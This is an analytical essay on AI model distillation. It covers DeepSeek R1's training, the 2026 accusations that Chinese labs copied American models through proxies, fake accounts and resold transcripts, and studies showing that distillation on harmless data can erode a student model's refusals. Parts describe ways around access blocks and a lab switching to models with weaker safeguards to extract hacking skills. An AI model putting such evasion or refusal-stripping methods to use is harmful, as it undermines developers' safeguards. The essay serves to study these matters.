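If 2 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each right answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the two right ones. This process, which doesn't use OpenAI's models, raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the finished R1's.

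However, the method works only if the base model sometimes produces a correct answer. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, but a model that solves it 0.1% of the time has less than a 2% chance. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, similarly says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that reinforcement learning took answers the base model was already relatively likely to give and made them its most likely ones. OpenAI's answers on the web may have improved the base model's answers. If so, DeepSeek benefited from OpenAI's models, as did every other developer that trained on the same pages.

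R1-Zero was good at mathematics but a poor assistant, as it mixed English and Chinese and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in further stages, and the scores at each stage show which ones produced its behavior as an assistant. In the table, IFEval measures how often a model follows explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers its answer to another model's.

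| Model | Main addition | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | A few thousand readable reasoning examples, in place of R1-Zero's training | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
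| R1 | Reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The largest gain on AlpacaEval came in the last stage, when DeepSeek introduced its reward models. To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair of answers to the same prompt four times, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The prompts came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share them. To train the safety model, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe under its own guidelines.

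Reinforcement learning therefore explains R1's mathematical ability much better than the style of its answers. DeepSeek had V3 judge the pairs of answers, so if V3 had learned from ChatGPT's answers, some of ChatGPT's preferences could have reached R1 through those judgments. R1-Zero's success doesn't rule this out.

### OpenAI's memo to Congress

OpenAI detailed its accusation in a memo to the House Select Committee on February 12, 2026. Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters, who saw the memo, quote its charge that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of American laboratories. The Taipei Times report describes more concern about R1's successor than about the original R1.

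OpenAI had found accounts associated with DeepSeek employees that reached its models through third-party routers, which hid where the requests came from. It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' answers automatically, and described networks of unauthorized resellers. Mahmood also testified that OpenAI had seen similar behavior from several other Chinese developers and some university laboratories, and that copiers were now also using its models to filter training data and simulate human feedback. Simulated feedback can substitute for the preference data that OpenAI keeps secret.

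These claims were much more specific than the 2025 claims, but they mostly concerned access. Hiding a connection suggests that the user expects to be refused, and collecting answers automatically suggests that the user plans to use them in bulk. Neither shows how much of the material went into a released model, or how much it improved that model. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond, and that OpenAI declined to comment on the memo. DeepSeek had last revised its R1 paper in January 2026, so its answers there do not address the routers or the resellers. Anthropic published its own accusations eleven days after the memo, including that DeepSeek had used Claude.

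Some versions of the accusation went beyond the evidence. Mahmood told the committee that DeepSeek had probably used a few accounts to create "a few thousand data samples" for R1, and cited DeepSeek's own paper. But according to that paper, the few thousand examples came from R1-Zero, and V3 and human annotators improved the wording. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, was more careful in a memo that ASIS International reported in April. He warned that foreign developers could use distillation to release products that appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks, which leaves open how well the copies do outside those benchmarks.

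### The joint advisory of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The document names six companies and says they took billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The table covers five of them. The sixth, Z.AI, had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

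| Company | Period given | Models it is said to have distilled | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok 4, and several Claude and Gemini models | Legal work, writing, question answering, agentic functions, assistant behavior, SFT |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, other Claude models, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and others | SFT, reinforcement learning, software engineering, mathematics |
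| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service dialogue, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning, reinforcement learning, SFT, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models and the GPT-5 family | Coding and agentic functions |

According to the agencies, the companies used cloud providers, a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and services that combine many models behind one interface. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When an American company blocked one route, their software switched to another.

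There is some evidence that rivals want a good assistant's behavior as well as its skills. The Frontier Model Forum had not included conduct in its list of usual targets, but the agencies list "coach/assistant capabilities" and "SFT optimization" among DeepSeek's targets, and customer service dialogue among Alibaba's. The terms are vague, however. "SFT optimization" could mean collecting example answers on any subject, and a coach could be a mathematics tutor. The DeepSeek list does not mention refusals, honesty or resistance to pressure.

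### Dates and costs

The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available by then, along with GPT-4o mini if that is what the agencies mean by "GPT-4 Mini". The earliest Claude model listed, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025.

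Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and either update could have used Claude 3.7. It then moved its reasoning work into the V3 line, releasing V3.1 in August and the final version of V3.2 in December. V3.2 could have drawn on all twelve models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so no version of R1 or V3 could have learned from them by mid-2025. Most likely, the agencies combined several campaigns and gave too early an end date.

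The error makes the list a poor guide to the original R1, though it doesn't rule out copying. The list also leaves out o1, the OpenAI model whose reasoning R1 allegedly copied. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have supplied ordinary answers, but not the long reasoning that made R1 notable. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from its users.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it omits the true cost of the data that DeepSeek got through distillation. The figure comes from the V3 technical report and covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Turning the base model into R1 cost a further $294,000, according to Scientific American. These figures understate what it costs to build such a model from nothing, but distilled data would add little to them at market prices. OpenAI charged about $10 per million tokens for GPT-4o's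 answers in late 2024, so ten billion tokens would have cost about $100,000, less than 2% of $5.6 million.

The agencies may instead mean what OpenAI spent to build the teacher model. That is a fair complaint about who paid for the research, but it concerns the API rather than published data.

### How much distillation contributed

The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation forms the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't measure how much the data helped them. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3's base model, yet the 4.3 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning set were enough for a whole stage of post-training.

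Mahmood instead argues from timing. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones, and Mahmood thinks independent work would be very unlikely to produce such a steady gap, while distillation naturally would. But the gap could also be steady because Chinese labs follow published research or face a lasting shortage of chips. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%.

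Both Mahmood and Just Security concede that the contribution of distillation is hard to measure from outside. Just Security also quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, calling distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, and cites a similar judgment from the Brookings Institution. Neither judgment includes a figure. The closest thing to a measurement comes from R1-Zero, which reached nearly all of R1's score in competition mathematics without a teacher model, so distillation was probably not necessary for the original R1's reasoning. The evidence of large-scale querying is much stronger for the Chinese models of 2026, but no comparable experiment shows what the companies would have achieved without it.

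### What OpenAI's data would have added

Every copying route described in the memo and the advisory begins with access to a working model, and neither document accuses DeepSeek of obtaining OpenAI's alignment data. The agencies' three main recommendations also concern access: detecting suspicious use, subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, and sharing intelligence between companies. If the accusations are true, DeepSeek copied what it wanted while the dataset stayed secret. If DeepSeek's denial is true, the secrecy still made little difference, because the company built a close competitor mostly through its own reinforcement learning.

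The dataset would still have been useful to DeepSeek, mostly in the last stage of R1's training, when DeepSeek needed preference pairs and safety labels and had to make its own. Making the pairs took at least 264,000 judgments by V3, a small expense for a company that had just trained a base model. OpenAI's data might have offered better judgments and more borderline requests. AlpacaEval is a poor measure of how much these would have improved R1, because it hardly tests whether a model refuses or admits ignorance when it should.

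Secrecy also made the dispute harder to resolve. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 but published only samples of its training data. If it had released all 800,000 fine-tuning examples, OpenAI could have compared them with its records of the suspicious accounts' prompts and the models' responses.

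## The distillation campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026

OpenAI and the US agencies described at length how Chinese companies reached American models, but only vaguely what the companies asked them. Anthropic has been more specific. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven, including the same three. Queries cost money and carry some risk, so a company's choice of queries is good evidence of what it wants from a rival's model.

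The table gives Anthropic's figures. An exchange is presumably one request and Claude's reply. In "agentic" tasks, a model works through many steps and uses tools such as a code editor or a browser. Anthropic gave no dates for the campaigns it reported in February, and no counts for SenseTime or for MiniMax's later activity.

| Company | Reported | Period | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
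| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long agentic tasks |
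| Moonshot AI | September | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces, partly from its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, partly from users of coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, grading, data cleaning |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions, rebuilt conversations, grading |

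The September campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times February's total. The campaigns lasted such different lengths of time that their totals are a poor measure of which company was most active. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days averaged about 860,000 a day, more than half of Alibaba's daily average if Alibaba's campaign ran for the full three months. At that rate, DeepSeek matched its February total about every four hours. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported that Anthropic had also accused Alibaba in June. The September count probably includes many of those 28 million, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

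Google described a much smaller campaign the same February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini show its full reasoning, across a wide variety of tasks and in languages other than English. Google concluded that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in those languages. It said its systems recognized the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. Google named no company and attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private firms around the world, so the practice is not limited to China. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) fairly called the publication a self-assessment that presents Google as both the victim and the hero.

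### Anthropic's evidence and the replies

Anthropic is an interested party too. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. In February it argued that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, so that progress should not count as evidence that chip controls have failed. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that by June Anthropic was asking the US government for help against Alibaba while investors wondered how well it could defend its lead.

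Still, the accusations are detailed. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's public product plans. Some of the companies also had Claude write their software. SenseTime, for example, used it to build its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs, which would have let Anthropic see more of the project than it usually could from questions alone. But Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't verify its attributions.

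The accused companies have said little. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report and that DeepSeek did not answer a request Bloomberg sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not replied to a Chinese state newspaper when it published Chen and Zhang's (2026) article on the June accusation, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of kicking away the ladder.

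China's commerce ministry responded to the US agencies with a similar defense on September 9, the day before Anthropic's second report. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the American accusations groundless and distillation a common practice, and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because DeepSeek's license for R1 expressly allows distillation, as 林 notes, while Anthropic forbids it and does not sell Claude in China. The ministry's statement, as Xinhua reported it, also did not address the fake accounts.

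A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), made the more useful objection that Anthropic had used the label "distillation attack" for three different complaints: breaking a contract by training on Claude's answers, opening accounts by fraud, and secretly forwarding customers' data abroad. Fraud and misuse of customers' data would be wrong even if nobody trained a model. Only the complaint about training on Claude's answers concerns copying, and it is the one for which Anthropic offers the least evidence of harm.

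Anthropic's report also does not confirm the official claim that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The US government alleged in July that Moonshot had built K3 by distillation, and Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers then pointed to a lack of evidence. The agencies made the claim about Fable in a September advisory (Caixin Global, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, its strongest generally available model. The only attempt on Fable that it described was Zhipu's, and it said Moonshot had sent the great majority of its relayed requests to Opus, a less capable line. The agencies may have had other information.

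### What the counts leave out

Much of the traffic Anthropic counted did not produce new training examples. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and said Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot used some of its exchanges to answer customers, who thought they were talking to Kimi. Anthropic said Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, which could mean very few or nearly all of them.

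Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimated how much training data the February counts represented. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with the roughly 20 billion Ai2 used for the supervised fine-tuning of its open model Olmo 3. According to the post, the Moonshot and MiniMax total was enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model.

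By the same guess, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times the Olmo 3 set. Alibaba is unlikely to have fine-tuned a model on that much text from Claude. Its exchanges were probably shorter than guessed, or it discarded most of what it collected. Developers normally filter data this way, and DeepSeek did so for R1's training data.

Training on good answers from a strong teacher model may not improve the student. Interconnects notes that researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs, for reasons that are hard to predict. It adds that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which a lab has to run itself. For these reasons it doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese laboratories' post-training, but it was published in February, before anyone had reported campaigns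 on Alibaba's scale.

In September, Anthropic wrote that its own research had found "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. It also said that a distilled student could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little on those subjects. But the report doesn't include scores, the names of the student models or the number of exchanges used in the tests, so readers can't tell whether the student was a small model with a lot to learn or one that was already close to Claude.

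In an independent experiment, *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters on worked solutions from three commercial models, and compared it with the same model trained only on questions and final answers. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems, and MATH is a set of harder competition problems.

| Training | GSM8K (% correct) | MATH (% correct) |
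|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

On the easier problems, training on Claude's solutions raised the student's accuracy by 50 percentage points more than training on final answers alone, probably because the student learned to write out its steps before giving an answer. On the harder problems, the difference was 5 points. The three teachers produced nearly the same results on GSM8K, so a rival shut out of one could have used another. But a student that starts below 1% has far more to gain than Kimi or Qwen would, so the experiment can't show how much Claude helped either of them.

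### Buying judgments

In both its February and September reports, Anthropic lists the companies' main targets as agentic work and tool use, coding and data analysis, and logical reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum had named nearly the same targets. The rivals wanted abilities they could sell, especially to programmers.

The laboratories also used Claude to evaluate answers that other models had written. DeepSeek used it as a reward model, scoring answers against rubrics, or written lists of what a good answer should contain. Zhipu used it to judge outputs and to score and filter training data, and Xiaomi used it to rate the quality of certain answers. In one Zhipu project, a leading model from another American company solved hacking exercises and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results.

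For example, a laboratory could have its own model write eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, send all 80,000 to Claude for scoring, and keep the best and worst answer to each prompt. This would give it 10,000 preference pairs in which the rejected answers show its own model's mistakes, which a published dataset would not contain.

DeepSeek probably used Claude to score answers in batches. Interconnects called it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had done this during a reinforcement learning run, because DeepSeek had spread its access over so many accounts. Such a run needs scores at every step and would stall whenever Anthropic closed an account. DeepSeek's entire February campaign was also smaller than the set of 264,000 judgments it had obtained from its own V3 model to train R1's helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek therefore did not depend on Claude for judgments, though Claude may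 have been a better judge than V3.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that DeepSeek had Anthropic's rubrics, which tell a judge what to reward. DeepSeek presumably wrote its own and relied on Claude's skill in applying them. A rival could instead ask Claude which of two answers it prefers, without supplying a rubric, and get something closer to Anthropic's standard, as far as Claude has absorbed it. Published graders would supply the standard itself, but they would help only a rival that wanted its model to meet it.

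### Where the prompts came from

A rival that lacks the developer's prompts has to find its own, and the companies that Anthropic described did so in several ways.

Distillers could have Claude write the prompts. Anthropic said in February that some distillers want tens of thousands of different reinforcement learning tasks more than they want answers. Zhipu later had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi had it write both sides of conversations between a programmer and a model. Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives scores.

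Anthropic also reported that three companies sent their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days. DeepSeek selected people who used its models through certain coding tools and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus. Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and ran them through Claude afterward. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to gather this material, because most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending. This motive is a guess, as companies also commonly use free trials to win customers. Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers that it was forwarding their requests, and thought DeepSeek probably had not told its own.

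For coding, these prompts may well be better than anything in a developer's dataset, because they come from the people the rival wants to serve. They are less obviously a substitute for the borderline requests that developers collect to teach a model judgment, though ordinary traffic contains some of those too. Anthropic's examples include a user who wanted surveillance footage analyzed to see whether one tracked person was behaving abnormally, and engineers building a tool to compare people's movements with police records. A developer has to decide how its model should respond to requests like these, and a company that forwards them to Claude gets Claude's response. The company still lacks a large, organized collection with the easy and hard versions of a request side by side.

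Other companies bought transcripts of past conversations with Claude. Anthropic said SenseTime bought them from data vendors. The conversations came from people who used Claude through other companies' applications or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of setting up a reseller through a shell company to collect such conversations for itself. Its evidence for that purpose is circumstantial. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own.

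This trade resembles the Vicuna team's use of ShareGPT, except that ShareGPT's users had chosen to share their conversations. It also weakens the argument that a developer can control access to an API but not to a published dataset. Anthropic can close an account, but it can't recall conversations that a reseller has already logged, and the buyer doesn't need an account to use them. The transcripts still lack a training set's rejected drafts and grading instructions. The users who wrote the prompts were also trying to get work done and had no reason to probe Claude's limits.

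### Whether anyone wanted Claude's conduct

Only one target in the two reports clearly concerns a model's behavior. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive queries, such as questions about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Interconnects treated this as a minor part of an already small campaign.

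If Anthropic is right about the purpose, DeepSeek was using Claude's writing ability to produce alignment data for its own rules, which differ sharply from Anthropic's, rather than copying Claude's values. Anthropic's dataset would have been little help with that and might have hindered it, since its example answers on political subjects would presumably have pushed a student model away from DeepSeek's rules.

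Zhipu's behavior suggests that it didn't want Claude's refusals either. It first tried to collect hacking skills from Fable, but gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results. According to Anthropic, its staff then moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A company trying to learn which requests Claude refuses would have found the refusals useful, but Zhipu treated them as an obstacle.

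There are some signs of interest in Claude's manner. Moonshot showed Claude's answers to its customers as Kimi's, so it must have found the style acceptable, though it may have cared only that the answers were good. The joint advisory's mention of assistant behavior is another sign, though a vague one. A student model also picks up some of Claude's conduct whether or not its developer wants it. For example, a long coding session may include Claude asking before it deletes a file or admitting that a test still fails, and a student trained on the whole session learns from those passages as well as from the code.

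Anthropic's methods would also tend to miss a campaign aimed at copying Claude's conduct. It described the signs of distillation as huge volume, repetitive prompts and a concentration on a few valuable abilities, and it chose its September cases because they were notable or new. In 2023, a few thousand conversations were enough to copy ChatGPT's manner. A rival could collect that many in an afternoon, on varied subjects, while looking like a busy customer. The absence of such campaigns from Anthropic's reports is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. Copying Claude's judgment in difficult cases would take many more conversations, and neither of the two reports describes a company trying this.

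## Whether safety behavior is copied along with skill

The companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude mostly collected its outputs on coding and reasoning tasks, which may teach a student model little about what Claude refuses. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have warned that copies tend to lose the teacher's safeguards. Experiments since 2023 partly support this warning but also show that the result depends heavily on which questions the copier asks.

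### A medical model copied for $12

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) copied Meditron-7B, a language model specialized in medicine, using only its answers. They sent it 48,000 harmless questions from public medical datasets and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 25,000 of the answers. They used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing the model and training a small set of added parameters. The queries totaled about 28 million tokens, and the training took 16 hours on one graphics processor. Jahan and Sun put the cost at about $12.

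They then tested the teacher, the student and the original Llama on 50 harmful medical requests, such as how to forge a medical license. The safety classifier Llama Guard marked each answer safe or unsafe. In a second test, they used 5,000 harmful requests that another model had generated from the first 50.

| Model | Unsafe answers, 50 requests | Unsafe answers, 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 66% | 49% |
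| Llama 3 8B before training | 46% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on Meditron's answers | 86% | 65% |

The training made Llama less safe. In the smaller test, the student gave an unsafe answer every time the teacher did, and on ten more requests. Even training on 1,000 harmless questions about medical research raised Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 46% to 68%.

But the experiment is a poor test of whether a teacher's safety behavior can pass to a student, because the teacher, Meditron, showed little of it. Meditron did worse than the original Llama on the 50 requests and no better on the 5,000. Jahan and Sun also report that Meditron refused 86% of the 50 requests. That is hard to reconcile with the table, because at least half of Meditron's answers would have to be both refusals and unsafe.

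It is also unclear how much medical skill the student copied. On harmless questions, the student's answers were less similar to Meditron's than the original Llama's were by one measure (0.42 against 0.50), and only slightly more similar by another (0.35 against 0.32). The paper's conclusion that skills transfer but safety does not is therefore only half supported.

### Why harmless questions leave refusals behind

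Supervised fine-tuning computes its loss only on the prompts in the training set. If those prompts are all harmless, nothing in the loss rewards the student for refusing harmful ones. Suppose Llama initially refuses 90% of requests for a lethal dose of some drug. Fine-tuning it on medical exam questions could lower that rate without raising the loss. The rate is likely to fall, because thousands of examples train the model to answer medical questions, and the same parameters produce its response to the dangerous one.

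*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) found that student models from three families, which had already learned to refuse harmful requests, complied with more of them after training on harmless data. The training used a standard set of about 15,000 instructions, with both the set's own answers and a larger model's word-by-word probabilities. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Llama's compliance rate rose from 12% to 40% and Qwen's from 18% to 31%. On SORRY-Bench, another such collection, Gemma's rose from 16% to 51%. These were the largest increases, and on the easiest of the four tests no student complied with more than 6% of requests.

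The teacher was not the main cause, since training the same students on the instructions without any teacher raised Gemma's rate to 53% and Qwen's to 32%, although Llama's rose only to 23%. Formatting mattered more. When the training text left out the markers that normally frame a chat, Gemma's rate reached only 19% and Qwen's stayed at 18%. The students had presumably learned to associate those markers with doing what the user asked.

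A rival that trained on a developer's published examples of harmless tasks would run the same risk as one that bought similar answers through the API. It would need examples of refusals to preserve or copy that behavior.

### What the training prompts covered

Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley, who trained models to imitate ChatGPT in 2023, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave the imitation models RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw offensive text from language models, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. The imitation models wrote less toxic text than the original Llama, and the team concluded that they had inherited ChatGPT's safety guidelines and learned to abstain as it does. The paper graphs the improvement but doesn't give the scores. The test measures only offensive language, so a model that politely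 explained how to forge a prescription would do well on it.

Still, the Berkeley student models probably learned some refusals. Most of their training data came from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website, and some of these included requests that ChatGPT refused. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) noted in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that Vicuna, which was trained on conversations from the same website, refused to explain how to kill someone. Budathoki's medical student model had no such exchanges in its training data. It also started with refusals that harmless training could weaken, while the Berkeley models started as base models with no safety training to lose.

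DeepSeek's models provide a clearer test of whether coverage explains the difference, because R1 avoids a recognizable set of subjects. It often refuses to answer questions about sensitive Chinese politics or gives a stock answer favorable to China. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 avoided in this way and tested them on the six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Those models avoided between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts. They had learned R1's mathematical skills from 800,000 examples but almost none of its political caution, presumably because very few of the examples touched on politics.

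The researchers then added the missing examples. They mixed a few of R1's evasive answers about Taiwan into 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. With 10 such answers, the fine-tuned model evaded 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it evaded 95.5%. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. The evasiveness also spread to other political subjects that the 30 examples didn't mention. So a copier can reproduce a behavior from very few API answers if it asks about the right subject, at least when the behavior is as simple as giving a stock reply to nearly everything.

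Copying safety behavior seems to work less well in harder cases. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to copy the caution of OpenAI's o1-mini. The researchers trained three student models on its answers to about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages. All three then gave more unsafe answers on a separate test than before.

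| Model | Before training | All of o1-mini's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher's rate was 3.1%. Llama's increase was not statistically significant, but the other two models' increases persisted when the team repeated the training. Zhang and colleagues attributed part of the damage to the roughly one-third of o1-mini's answers that discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. When they kept only the plain refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before training. The students could copy a refusal but not the judgment needed to give a partial answer. They also got worse at school arithmetic, with Llama falling from 70% to about 62% whichever set of answers it was trained on.

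Wide coverage seems to help with conduct in general. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, built a set of 5,000 prompts that ranged from coding to requests near the edge of what a model should answer, and trained students on the teacher's responses to part of it. A judge model then tried to pick out the teacher's answer from each pair. Hasan defines the judge's advantage as

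advantage = |accuracy − 1/2|

so that a judge who can only guess has an advantage of 0. For Qwen, the advantage fell from 0.158 before training to 0.081 after it, which corresponds to a fall in accuracy from about 66% to 58%. The remaining differences were most visible in formatting, in technical subjects and in reactions to slightly altered prompts, not in the safety questions. But the teacher and the student came from the same family, so they probably behaved alike on many of those questions from the start.

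Safety behaviors other than refusal follow different patterns. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from reasoning teachers leaked private information less often than ordinary assistants did (50% of the time against 97% in one test). But the distilled models seldom admitted that they couldn't know an answer, declining only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended.

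### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Coverage can't explain everything, because some traits reach a student through data that has nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
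2. They throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers alone.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student often names the cat as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for a few animals, in an open Qwen model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports a later version of the experiment that used 25,800 number sequences. A student trained with the smallest possible LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a student trained on all its parameters did so 3% of the time.

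Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting point. In a simplified version of their argument, the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any set of prompts, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and Δ is

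Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student toward the teacher's parameters, or at worst sideways, and some of the trait can come along. If the student starts from a different model, its outputs respond differently to changes in its parameters, and the guarantee disappears.

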